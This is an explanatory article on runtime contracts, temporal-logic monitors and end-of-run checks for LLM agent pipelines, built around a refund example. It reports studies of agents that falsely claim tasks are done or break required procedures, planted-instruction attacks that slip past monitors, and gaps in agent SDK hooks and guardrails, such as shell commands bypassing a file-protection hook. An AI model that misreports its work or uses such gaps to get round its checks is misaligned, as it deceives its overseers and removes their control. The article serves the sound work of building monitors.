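# Runtime trace contracts and end-of-run checks on the final response of LLM agent pipelines

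## Agent runs, traces and contracts

An LLM agent pipeline is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the steps from a user's request to an answer. The model can look up records, change a database, send messages or hand part of the work to another model, and each choice depends on what the earlier steps returned. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports that such agents are used in customer service, software engineering and healthcare, where a wrong action can be irreversible. A runtime contract is a rule about the agent's work that a program can check. It may concern one step, the order of several steps, or the final answer. A strict pipeline delivers the answer only if every applicable contract holds.

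### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces output, usually text. To affect anything else, it needs tools, which are ordinary software that the application offers to it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. For example, it might call a refund tool with an order number and an amount. The application runs the tool's code and then sends the output back to the model in a second request. Finally, the model answers in text or makes more calls.

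The model proposes the refund and the application pays it. Ordinary code between these two steps can inspect the call and refuse it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, place their monitor there because, they argue, an agent's reasoning has external effects only through its tool calls. But the text that the user reads can also have external effects. When they replayed recorded attacks in which an attacker had planted instructions in a tool's output, 82 percent of the attacks that their monitor missed involved no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks acted through the agent's reply.

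Larger pipelines have several agents. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) describe an orchestrator that routes work among the agents, manages their shared memory and turns their decisions into tool actions. Their example is a helpdesk assistant that reads an incoming email, fetches the customer's history, queries a shipping service, drafts a reply and updates the ticket. They conclude that tests of such a system must cover the sequence of actions and side effects as well as the final answer.

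A run is one execution of the pipeline, from the user's request to the final response or an earlier stop. The final response is the answer or report that the pipeline would deliver to the user or the next program. The trace is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, tool results, and memory reads and writes.

### Why a correct-looking answer may rest on a bad run

An agent's final response may not match what actually happened. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. An outcome check tests only this final state, regardless of the steps that led to it.

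*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a false success when the agent reports the task as done but the environment shows that it is not. Advani examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark with simulated users. Among failed runs, 45 to 48 percent were false successes in the airline and retail domains, compared with 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated user could check the state independently. The labels come from pattern matching on the agent's closing message and agreed with human labels in 91.5 percent of a 200-run sample.

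The opposite case is harder to see. Suppose an agent refunds 38 dollars and only afterwards asks for the approval it needed. The database and the message to the customer are correct, but the agent broke the procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls a run a corrupt success if it reaches the right result while breaking a required procedure. The paper tested three models from 2025 on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and found that 27 to 78 percent of the reported successes included violations. That range needs some care because an LLM judge made the assessments, and the violations included unanswered user questions as well as breaches of policy. Even 27 percent is large, though, and an outcome check cannot reduce it because every corrupt success passes that check by definition.

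### Contracts before agents

Software contracts long predate LLM agents. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explained them with the example of a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Each party's obligation is the other's benefit, and the courier has no obligation if the package is too heavy.

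Meyer applied the same arrangement to routines, the units of code that other code calls. A precondition is what the caller must ensure before the call, so a violation is a bug in the caller. A postcondition is what the routine guarantees on return, so a violation is a bug in the routine. A class invariant is a property that every object of a given kind must have once it exists and after each operation available to outside callers. Meyer regarded runtime checks chiefly as a debugging aid that developers could switch off. He advised against testing the same condition on both sides of a call, since redundant checks make software more complex.

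Runtime verification contributed the idea of judging the run at hand. Model checking, an older technique, examines every execution that a model of the system allows and must show that all of them satisfy a given property. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes a narrower task, which is to decide whether the one observed execution satisfies the property. A program called a monitor does this by reading a finite trace and returning a verdict, either online, during the run, or offline, from a finished recording.

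A good verdict covers only one run and does not guarantee that the next will be good. But the method needs no model of the system, so it works on black boxes. This suits LLM agents well, since no one can enumerate what a language model might do. In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart already described software services as autonomous agents acting under contracts, and considered it nearly impossible to analyze such systems before execution.

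Meyer's preconditions and postconditions govern a single call. Many rules that programmers care about span several calls, such as opening a file before reading from it. *Trace contracts* (Moy and Felleisen, 2023) introduced a way to check many such rules in the programming language Racket. A trace contract is a predicate (a true-or-false test) on the sequence of values that pass through function calls and returns.

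Moy and Felleisen's first example is a Racket function that reports how many bytes a program has allocated since it started, including bytes since reclaimed. Its results should never fall, but in 2020 a developer reported that they did. An ordinary contract can require each result to be a natural number but cannot easily compare it with the previous one. The trace contract collects the results and tests whether the sequence is sorted, so a result of 0 after 100 and 200 immediately raises an error that identifies the function itself as at fault. Rereading the whole sequence at every call would take total time that grows as the square of the number of calls, so they let the programmer keep a summary instead, which in this example is the latest number.

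### When the supplier is a language model

All of this work assumed that someone had written the supplier's behaviour as code. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a program calls a model where it would once have called a parser or a policy check. The program still depends on a guarantee, for instance that the model chose one of the tools it was offered. But the same request can produce different replies, and text in the input, including text from an attacker, can steer the reply. The postcondition of such a call is therefore guaranteed only where the surrounding program checks it.

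The check has to stay in place for every run, because tests only sample a model's behaviour and don't guarantee it. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time. Meyer, by contrast, saw runtime checks as something to switch off once the software works.

How firmly a constraint holds depends on where it is implemented, and Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction to the model that nothing enforces, such as "never refund more than the order total." A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests, in this case by comparing the refund with the order total before paying. A capability-bound constraint is one that the model has no means of breaking. OpenAI's guide recommends a capability-bound design when the application already knows the order number.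 The model gets a refund tool that takes no order number, and the code fills it in, so the model cannot specify the wrong order.

Actual systems fall well short of this. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. At 82 percent of these places, the program checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3 percent satisfied the whole contract the call needed, and the programs failed to meet 63 percent of the expected constraints. LLM agents inferred the expected contracts from a description of each call's purpose, and human reviewers then checked them, so the figures measure how far programs fall short of these inferred contracts, not of what their developers had promised. For example, the coding agent Codewhale checks whether a model's reply contains a certain kind of code block and, if it does, runs the reply as Python without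 checking whether anyone has approved running it.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) also changes the content of contracts by adapting Meyer's three kinds of assertion to agents. Preconditions cover the evidence the agent must have and the requester's authority. Postconditions define a class of acceptable outcomes, because many differently worded replies, or a referral to a human, may be right. Invariants become prohibitions that something outside the model enforces. Xiao and colleagues keep Meyer's division of responsibility by giving each contract an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. If the policy service supplies invalid authorization data, the assumption has failed and the agent is not at fault.

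### The refund example

A small case is enough to show the main kinds of check. A customer reports that order 4417, worth 38 dollars, arrived damaged and asks for the money back. Five contracts govern the run:

- **C1:** The refund is at most the order total.
- **C2:** No refund takes place before approval.
- **C3:** A confirmation email follows each successful refund.
- **C4:** Every figure in the final response appears in a tool result.
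- **C5:** Every action that the final response claims has a successful tool result.

Such rules are common in the literature. Xiao and colleagues use a refund policy that requires prior approval and caps refunds at 42 dollars, and discuss requiring a confirmation after each refund. Anthropic's sample evaluation of a support agent includes an identity check, a refund of at most 100 dollars and a confirmation. C4 and C5 resemble data faithfulness and execution consistency, two tests that Cao and colleagues apply to all of an agent's messages, but C4 and C5 apply only to the final response.

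A run that satisfies all five contracts could leave this trace:

| Step | Event | Content of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | Request to refund damaged order 4417 |
| 2 | Order lookup | Result: order 4417, total $38.00 |
| 3 | Approval request | Arguments: order 4417, $38.00. Result: approved |
| 4 | Refund | Arguments: order 4417, $38.00. Result: success |
| 5 | Confirmation email | Arguments: customer's address, refund notice. Result: sent |
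| 6 | Final response | States that the agent refunded $38.00 for order 4417 and sent a confirmation |

A monitor can check a step contract using the record of a single step. Paduraru and colleagues write the contract as a function from records to {0, 1}, where 0 means a violation. A trace contract concerns several steps, and its function takes a whole trace or a prefix (the trace up to some step). An end-of-run check happens just before the run finishes and covers the final response or duties not yet fulfilled.

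| Contract | Kind | What satisfies it in this trace |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Step contract | Step 4 refunds $38.00, and the total is $38.00 |
| C2 | Trace contract | Approval at step 3, refund at step 4 |
| C3 | Trace contract, with an end-of-run check for open duties | Refund at step 4, email at step 5 |
| C4 | End-of-run check on the final response | 38.00 and 4417 both appear in the result of step 2 |
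| C5 | End-of-run check on the final response | Steps 4 and 5 both report success |

C1 belongs in the first row only if the record of step 4 includes a copy of the order total, which arrives at step 2. Paduraru and colleagues put a filtered snapshot of the system's state in each record, and that snapshot could include the total. Without the copy, the monitor would have to read two steps, and C1 would be a trace contract.

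C2 and C3 both concern order, C2 before a refund and C3 after it. C2 requires that every refund at step *i* have an approval at some step *j* < *i*. The trace already contains everything the monitor needs when the agent proposes the refund, so the monitor can decide before any money moves. C3 requires that every successful refund at step *i* have a confirmation email at some step *k* > *i*. After step 4 the agent therefore has an obligation, something it must still do before the run may end as a success, and step 5 discharges it. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, expresses both rules compactly.

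C4 and C5 can only be checked at step 6, when there is a final response to compare with the tool results. Paduraru and colleagues classify checks on the final response as step contracts because the arrival of a particular type of step triggers them. A separate name, end-of-run checks, is useful here because these checks also need earlier tool results and are the last chance to withhold the response.

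An outcome check on the same run would query the database for a single 38-dollar refund on order 4417 and find it, without reading any of the six records.

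## Recording a run and checking each step

A monitor can enforce C1, the cap on refunds, only if it receives the refund call before the payment system does. At step 4 of the example run, the model outputs a call that would refund 38 dollars on order 4417. The monitor intercepts the call, selects the contracts for that type of action and evaluates them. It then allows, rewrites or blocks the call. If the tool runs, the monitor adds the result and the verdict to the trace.

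Paduraru and colleagues develop this cycle in their March 2026 framework. Its central data structure, the Message-Action Trace, has one structured record per step. Their paper describes a method but reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how many bad actions such a monitor would stop in practice.

### What a record contains

The record of step *t* has nine fields:

rₜ = ⟨t, iₜ, role(iₜ), ŝₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, provₜ, contractsₜ, verdictₜ⟩

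For the refund, they could hold the following:

| Field | Meaning | Content at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| t | Step number | 4 |
| iₜ | Agent that acts | Support agent |
| role(iₜ) | That agent's role | Handles refunds |
| ŝₜ | Filtered snapshot of the system's state | Order 4417, total $38.00, refund approved |
| aₜ | Action | Refund call: order 4417, $38.00 |
| oₜ₊₁ | What the environment returns | Success |
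| provₜ | Provenance links | The call derives from the order lookup at step 2 |
| contractsₜ | Step contracts for this type of action | C1 |
| verdictₜ | Outcome of the checks | Pass, no violations |

The snapshot keeps only what the monitor needs, such as identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters, to limit the private data in the trace. This restricts what a contract can test. With a hash of the customer's email address, a contract can check that the confirmation goes to the same address, but not which domain the address belongs to.

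The type of action determines which step contracts apply. Tool calls trigger policy checks, memory writes trigger checks for unsafe content, and final responses trigger checks for unsupported claims and personal data.

A provenance link connects two items in the trace and names the relation between them. A "returns" link joins the refund call to its success message, and a "supports" link can join that message to a claim in the final response. A "derived from" link joins the refund call to the order lookup that supplied the amount. "Derived from" links are the hardest to establish, because no log records how the model carried the amount from one step to the other. Xiao and colleagues infer such origins by matching values. In their tests on planted instructions, they counted a recipient as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message. The method misses information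 that the model has reworded.

The verdict has four parts: whether the step passed, which contracts it violated, how severe the violation was, and how the system responded, such as by retrying or blocking. Severity can be hard or soft. For example, exceeding the order total would probably be a hard violation, and writing an overlong message a soft one. Paduraru and colleagues also use severity as a numerical weight in stress tests, which search for small disturbances, such as a delayed tool reply, that make a run violate its contracts.

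### Allowing, rewriting or blocking

In this framework, each agent has a capability set, which lists the services, parameter ranges and call rates it is allowed. An action may proceed only if the set contains every capability the action needs. An agent that is only allowed to draft replies therefore cannot issue a refund, even if an email persuades it to try.

A policy mediator also examines each proposed call together with the snapshot, and allows, rewrites or blocks it. A rewrite can remove sensitive text, bring a number into the permitted range or turn a risky action into a request for approval. If the model proposed a 50-dollar refund on the 38-dollar order, the mediator could lower it to 38 dollars. The pipeline should then tell the model about the change, or the final response may wrongly report a 50-dollar refund.

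The record is complete only once the tool has returned, but a check that prevents a bad refund has to finish before the tool runs. Xiao and colleagues' monitor therefore runs tests on the call and the session state before execution, and tests on the result when it arrives. If a test on the result fails, the monitor can still keep bad data from the model, but it cannot reverse a payment the tool has already made.

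Every record includes a verdict, so finding the first violating step mostly means reading the trace from the start. The monitor also evaluates trace contracts on each prefix of the trace, so a rule about several steps fails at the step that completes the first prefix that violates it. The record at that step identifies the agent, the action and the contract. Paduraru and colleagues suggest that, over many runs, the position of the first violation shows whether failures tend to start early, in planning and delegation, or late, in tool actions.

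The first violation may occur later than the mistake that caused it. If the lookup at step 2 returned the wrong order, C1 might not fail until step 4, and an engineer would have to follow the provenance link back to find the cause. To make that possible, the framework also stores what is needed to repeat the run, including random seeds and cached tool outputs. Engineers can also use the stored run as a regression test after someone changes a prompt or a policy.

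### From a written rule to a test

Developers need a notation for such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language in which a rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response. Their first example concerns money transfers. The event is a proposed transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. In the same format, C1 could read:

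```
rule @cap_refund
trigger refund
check amount_exceeds_order_total
enforce stop
end
```

The rule counts as violated when all of its conditions are true. The contracts of Paduraru and colleagues instead return 1 when all is well, so it is easy to make a mistake when translating between the two. AgentSpec offers four responses to a violation: stop the run, ask the user, perform a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Its implementation for LangChain, a popular agent framework, intercepts the run before an action, after a result and when the agent finishes.

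Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on a coding agent, using 25 kinds of risky request with 30 requests of each kind. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 attempts, or 79 percent. The rules flagged nothing in two categories because the code did not contain the requested flaw, and without those categories the share is 91 percent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the test is better evidence of what the rule language can express than of how well the rules cover new risks. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and these caught 87 percent of the remaining risky code.

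The word "amount_exceeds_order_total" hides the actual work, since someone has to define it as a computation on the record. Xiao and colleagues do this with a fixed vocabulary of predicates. Each is a deterministic function of the session's state, the action and a parameter such as a limit or a text pattern. The main kinds are easy to show on the refund:

| What the test reads | Example | When the monitor can decide |
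|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The call is to the refund tool | Before the tool runs |
| Arguments | The amount is at most the order total | Before |
| Session context | The order number matches the customer's order | Before |
| Permissions | The caller may issue refunds | Before |
| Counters | The run contains at most one refund | Before |
| Result | The tool's output reports success | After |

Suppose the limit is 42 dollars and the agent, with approval, proposes a refund of 50. The test for a refund call is true, but the test that the amount is at most 42 is false, so the monitor rejects the call before any money moves. To check a limit on the number of refunds, the monitor has to add the proposed refund to the count first, then subtract it if it rejects the call. Otherwise, a blocked attempt would use up the customer's only refund.

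A language model can help write these rules without being used in the checks. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a model turns a sentence from a policy into a formula with placeholders, and ordinary code replaces the placeholders with predicates from the vocabulary. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Since no model runs during the check, the check is fast and always gives the same verdict for the same record. On one benchmark it took 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with about 50 for a classifier and 500 for a filter based on a language model.

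### What a test on the record cannot detect

Deterministic tests are reliable, but they can check only a narrow set of things. A test of the tool name and arguments in the refund call for order 4417 can't establish whether the goods really arrived damaged, because the call is the same either way. Xiao and colleagues ran into this limit when they turned the policies of tau2-bench into contracts. Their library holds 37 rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and omits the rules that need facts from the database. A monitor with its own access to the database could check some of the omitted rules, but it would add another query and another component to trust.

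An attack can also use only legitimate values. Of the planted-instruction attacks that their monitor missed, 18 percent led the agent to make a tool call in which every argument was acceptable on its own, so the monitor had no suspicious recipient or amount to flag.

For a similar reason, the contracts cannot detect harm that lies in the meaning of a text. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent interactions, they caught 87 percent of the unsafe ones, and those they missed were unsafe in what was said or meant rather than in the procedure. Pattern matching on code is also fragile. AgentSpec's example test for file deletion looks for the command "rm" in the program, so a program that deletes files another way would pass.

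Xiao and colleagues distinguished these limits from faulty measurement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. Their contracts caught 75.1 percent of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Supplying the true value of the most influential predicate, which reports whether the main action succeeded, raised this only to 75.4 percent. Nearly all the remaining failures were cases that no contract covered, so adding rules would have helped far more than measuring predicates more accurately. The calculation assumes that the agent framework reports events faithfully, since a monitor cannot check a call that never reaches it.

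### How existing programs check their models

A sound test also has to run on every path, and the program has to act on the result. In an October 2026 study, Weng and colleagues found that only 5.3 percent of model calls satisfied their whole contract, and they examined where the rest went wrong. The study covered 40 agent systems with 13.4 million lines of code in four languages. One LLM agent inferred the expected contracts without access to this code, and a second extracted the constraints that the code actually implements.

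The second agent found 5,017 constraints. Of these, 70.5 percent were code-checked and 7.6 percent were capability-bound. The other 22 percent or so were only requests in the prompt. Some of those requests would be trivial to check. TradingAgents, a finance agent, asks its model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code tests only whether the reply contains a tool call. The study found 268 constraints on form that existed only in a prompt.

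Programs failed to meet 72 percent of the expected constraints on the model's reply, compared with 62 percent of those on the situation before the call and 47 percent of those on the request. This gap exists even though the programs use code to check 97 percent of their constraints on replies. The usual reason is that the code tests whether a reply has the right format but not whether its content is acceptable. Where the expected contract required a capability limit, the program had one in only 25 percent of cases and relied on a code check instead in another 40 percent.

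Several programs had checks that their own code made ineffective. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safeguard in which a model judges whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the six paths through this code allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty or unreadable. Programmers call it failing open when an error in a check lets the action proceed. In Skyvern, a browser agent, the policy check correctly denied a click in every test run, but the code that performs the clicks never read the decision.

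Most of the 1,697 gaps could do little harm, but the researchers judged 290 to be exploitable. For 114 of these, the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the path to harm. The 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. Not all of the 38 needed an attacker. In all five runs, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, chose a tool outside the list it was offered because the model invented tool names that happened to exist.

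Adding the missing check in code stopped the original exploit for all 38 faults and closed 23 of them completely. This is good evidence that code checks work at known weak points, though it does not show that developers would find those points unaided. Twenty-two faults did not trigger, usually because the model refused to produce the harmful value or a safety filter blocked it. That protection may disappear when the developer switches models.

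### Where frameworks attach the checks

Most developers use a framework to run the loop of model calls and tool calls, so a monitor can intervene only at the points described in the framework's documentation. As of November 2026, the major frameworks offer checks on tool calls and on the final output, but none covers everything by default.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK provides hooks, which are functions that run at set events. A PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call and can deny it or change its arguments. If any PreToolUse hook denies a call, the call is blocked even if other hooks allow it. A PostToolUse hook runs after the call and can replace the result before the model receives it. A Stop hook runs when the agent is about to finish and can perform an end-of-run check.

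A hook can cover fewer actions than its author intended. In Anthropic's example, a hook protects a configuration file by denying calls to the Write and Edit tools, but it does not run if the model changes the file with a shell command. If a PreToolUse hook times out, the SDK blocks the call, but if the hook crashes, the call by default goes on to the normal permission process. Developers can change that default for PreToolUse but not for Stop. An agent finishes even if its Stop hook crashes or times out, and hooks may not run at all when the agent reaches its turn limit. A strict pipeline built on this SDK should therefore deliver a response only if it has recorded a pass for that response.

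In Google's Agent Development Kit, the equivalent functions are callbacks, which developers can place before and after an agent, a model call or a tool call. A callback on one agent or tool does not cover the others. For rules that should hold everywhere, developers can register a plugin once with the runner, the component that executes the agents. The plugin then applies to every agent, tool and model call under that runner.

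In OpenAI's Agents SDK, guardrail coverage depends partly on an agent's position in the workflow. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent, output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails only on the tools they are attached to. OpenAI's *Guardrails* adds that tool guardrails do not apply to hosted tools or to the built-in tools for computer use, shell commands and file patches. They also do not apply to handoffs, in which one agent passes the work to another, because handoffs run through a separate path. An agent in the middle of a workflow can therefore use the built-in shell tool without triggering any of the three kinds of guardrail.

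By default, input guardrails run alongside the agent, so a tool may already have acted before a guardrail flags the input. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the guardrails to finish. Approval requests apply more broadly than guardrails, since a tool that requires approval pauses the run even when a nested agent calls it.

For workflows with several agents, OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. C1 would then go in the refund tool's code, where it would apply no matter which agent made the call.

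## Rules about order, and when a verdict is final

A check inside the refund tool can enforce C1 because the rule depends only on the call and the order total. C2 and C3 depend on other steps, because C2 requires an approval before any refund and C3 requires a confirmation email after each successful one. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitors provided guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Rules about order need a notation with an exact meaning for both finished runs and runs still in progress.

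### Temporal logic on finite traces

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is such a notation. It starts from propositions, statements that are true or false at each step of a trace. The refund example needs four:

- *approved*: an approval request comes back approved.
- *refund*: the agent calls the refund tool.
- *refunded*: the refund tool reports success.
- *email*: the agent sends the confirmation email.

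Temporal operators then relate the steps to one another:

| Operator | Written | When it holds at a given step |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G *p* | *p* holds at this step and at every later one |
| Eventually | F *p* | *p* holds at this step or at some later one |
| Next | X *p* | There is a next step, and *p* holds there |
| Until | *p* U *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that |

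Classical LTL describes infinite traces, which suits programs that never stop. An agent's run ends, so monitors for agents use LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. The change affects what some formulas mean. For example, G F *email* requires the emails to go on forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that the last step is an email. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), showed that LTLf can express less than it first appears to, and proposed a more expressive logic that requires essentially no extra computation.

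In this notation, C2 becomes:

(¬*refund* U *approved*) ∨ G ¬*refund*

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The first half requires an approval, with no refund before it. The second half allows runs with no refund at all. Without the second half, an agent that correctly turned down a request would violate C2, because "until" requires the approval to happen at some point. One of Xiao and colleagues' refund contracts has this stricter meaning, so it requires an approval even in runs with no refund.

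C3 becomes:

G (*refunded* → F *email*)

Both formulas allow more than a careful reader of the English might expect. C2 permits any number of refunds on any order after one approval, and C3 allows a single email at the end to cover three refunds. Fixing this requires formulas that mention order numbers.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor has to judge a run before it knows how the run will end. It therefore needs to know whether the trace so far satisfies the formula, and also whether later steps could change that. This gives four verdicts:

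- **Permanently satisfied:** every possible continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Permanently violated:** every possible continuation violates it.
- **Currently satisfied:** the run would pass if it ended now, but some continuation violates the formula.
- **Currently violated:** the run would fail if it ended now, but some continuation satisfies the formula.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) calls these states true, false, temporarily true and temporarily false. On the compliant refund run, they develop as follows:

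| After step | Event | C2: no refund before approval | C3: email after each refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| 2 | Order lookup | Currently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| 3 | Approval | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
| 4 | Refund | Permanently satisfied | Currently violated |
| 5 | Confirmation email | Permanently satisfied | Currently satisfied |
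| 6 | Final response, run ends | Permanently satisfied | Satisfied, because the run is over |

C3 is currently violated after step 4, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Every compliant run with a refund passes through this state, so blocking on it would make refunds impossible. A monitor should therefore block only when a violation is permanent.

Suppose the agent refunds the money at step 3, asks for approval at step 4 and then finishes without sending an email. C2 becomes permanently violated at step 3, so the late approval doesn't change its verdict. C3 is currently violated from step 3 until the run ends, and only then does it fail.

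A finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace and moves between a fixed set of states, shows the difference. The automaton for C2 has three states: waiting for approval, approved, and broken. Once it enters either of the last two, it stays there. The automaton for C3 has two states, nothing owed and email owed, and can always move from either one to the other, so no verdict on C3 is final while the run continues.

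### Which rules a monitor can enforce

When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor adds the call to a trial copy of the trace and evaluates C2 before the tool runs. If there has been no approval, C2 is permanently violated on that copy. The monitor then rejects the call and removes it from the copy, so C2 is currently satisfied again. No money has moved, and the agent can still ask for approval and try again.

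C3 has no such moment. An agent that never sends the email may spend its remaining steps on harmless lookups and messages, and the monitor cannot show at any point that the email will not come.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) made this difference precise. It studied mechanisms that watch a program's execution and stop it when it is about to break a policy. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, such monitors can enforce only policies that are safety properties. Every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, a beginning that no continuation can repair. C2 is a safety property, since any run that violates it contains a first refund without approval. C3 requires that something eventually happen, so it has no bad prefix. Logicians call this kind of requirement a liveness property.

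Schneider's limit applies to monitors that can only stop the run. A pipeline that can also add actions could send the confirmation itself after every successful refund, so the model would not have to. That is probably the better design for a fixed notice like this one, but it works less well when the required action takes judgment, such as explaining to a customer why the refund was smaller than expected.

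A pipeline can also treat the final response as an event. The rule then becomes "after a refund, no final response before the email", which has the same form as C2 and is a safety property. The metaconstraints in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints* offer a general way to write such rules, because they let one formula refer to the current verdict on another. For example, a metaconstraint could forbid the agent from finishing while C3 is currently violated.

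This does not cover every way a run can end. If the run crashes or reaches its turn limit after the refund, the agent never proposes a final response, so the rule about finishing is satisfied even though the customer has not received an email. The pipeline therefore has to evaluate C3 itself at the end of every run, however the run ends.

### Giving the duty a deadline

A deadline makes an open duty easier to enforce. Suppose the email must be the very next action after the refund:

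G (*refunded* → X *email*)

If the agent proposes a lookup instead, no continuation can repair the trace, so the monitor can reject the lookup. Xiao and colleagues enforce rules of this form. Once the refund has gone through, their monitor gives the agent the name of the next tool to call and rejects anything else. "Next" means the agent's next action, because their trace does not count tool results and user messages as separate positions.

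Requiring the email to come immediately after the refund can be too strict. If the agent must look up the customer's address before writing the email, the rule forbids a call the agent needs to make. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agent traces, provides a looser rule called WithinSteps, which requires one tool to follow another within *k* calls. With *k* = 2, the agent may make one other call between the refund and the email. The definition counts from the first call of the first tool, so a second refund in the same run would need a separate rule.

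Before each tool call, AgentLTL's monitor checks only enforceable constraints, meaning those that at least one prefix of a trace can refute (a "bad prefix"). WithinSteps is enforceable because the monitor can refute it once the window has passed. AgentLTL evaluates pure liveness constraints such as C3 offline, on the finished trace, because no prefix can refute them. A strict pipeline has to run this evaluation before it delivers the response, because a later check could detect a bad response but not stop it from going out.

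Requiring a constraint to have at least one bad prefix is weaker than Schneider's condition, which requires every violation to have one. If a developer joined C2 and C3 into one constraint, the result would count as enforceable under the weaker condition, because a refund before approval is a bad prefix. But a run with an approved refund and no email would violate the constraint without producing a bad prefix. Constraints that mix the two kinds of rule therefore need both checks.

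Even a rule with a deadline needs a check at the end of the run. If the agent refunds the money and the run stops immediately, the formula with X is violated because there is no next step. Before the run ended, the violation was not yet permanent, since an email could still have followed. The monitor can catch a violation during the run only if the agent's next step after the refund is something other than the email.

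Time limits add another difficulty because a monitor can reject a lookup but cannot stop time from passing. If the email is due within ten minutes, the monitor needs a timer to notice that the deadline has been missed, and by then it can only report the violation.

### Assumptions, guarantees and residual formulas

ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) uses LTLf for both online and offline checking. A run satisfies a contract if *A* → *G* holds, where *A* is the contract's assumption and *G* its guarantee. The assumption may refer only to what the environment controls, such as tool results, user input and permissions. The guarantee may also refer to the agent's own calls.

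The two formulas together give a contract one of three values during the run:

| Value | During the run | When the run has ended |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption is permanently violated | The assumption is false |
| FAIL | The guarantee is permanently violated, and the assumption is not | The assumption is true and the guarantee is false |
| ACTIVE | Neither of these | Both are true |

If the contract for C2 assumes valid authorization data and the policy service returns invalid data, the contract becomes IDLE. If the data are valid but the agent proposes a refund before approval, the contract becomes FAIL. During a run, ACTIVE means only that nothing has gone irreversibly wrong, so C3 is ACTIVE while the email is outstanding. If the email is still outstanding when the run ends, C3 becomes FAIL.

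Blame can also change at the end of a run. If an assumption is about something that should happen later, the guarantee may fail before anyone knows whether the assumption will hold. ContrAgent reports FAIL at that point, but the final verdict is IDLE if the assumption turns out to be false.

In theory, ContrAgent compiles each formula into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. The monitor tracks counts and amounts outside the automaton and tells it only whether each comparison with a numerical limit is true, which keeps the number of states finite.

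In practice, ContrAgent does not build the whole automaton. It uses formula progression, in which the monitor stores a residual formula that describes what the rest of the run must satisfy, and rewrites it after every event. C2 shows the idea. Until approval, its residual is the original formula. An approval turns the residual into "true", and a refund before approval turns it into "false". For C3, the residual after a refund is:

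G (*refunded* → F *email*) ∧ F *email*

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the monitor now tracks the original rule and one email that still has to be sent. When the email goes out, the monitor drops that added requirement. A second refund before the email would add another copy of F *email*, but the two copies simplify to one. If the run ends while F *email* remains, C3 fails.

The residual contains all the information about past events that later checks require, so the monitor never rereads the trace. The time to check each event depends on the formulas and predicates, not on the number of earlier steps. Moy and Felleisen similarly saved time by replacing a growing list of results with the latest number. ContrAgent's median check before a call took about 0.1 milliseconds with 38 to 65 contracts loaded.

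Progression can report a permanent violation late. Suppose a single contract combines C3 with a ban on emails after the agent closes the ticket. The agent closes the ticket and then proposes a refund. After the refund, the residual requires an email and forbids all emails, so the run cannot succeed. A complete automaton would show this at the refund. Progression reports a violation only when the residual simplifies to "false", and a simplifier may not detect the contradiction. The monitor would then let the refund through and report the failure later.

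Xiao and colleagues also prove when the online and end-of-run verdicts agree. If the assumption holds on a finished trace and the guarantee is a safety property, the end verdict is FAIL if and only if the exact online verdict was FAIL on some prefix. If the finished trace violates the guarantee, it has a bad prefix, and the online verdict on that prefix must be FAIL because the assumption can still hold. Conversely, no continuation of a bad prefix can satisfy the guarantee, so the finished trace violates it too.

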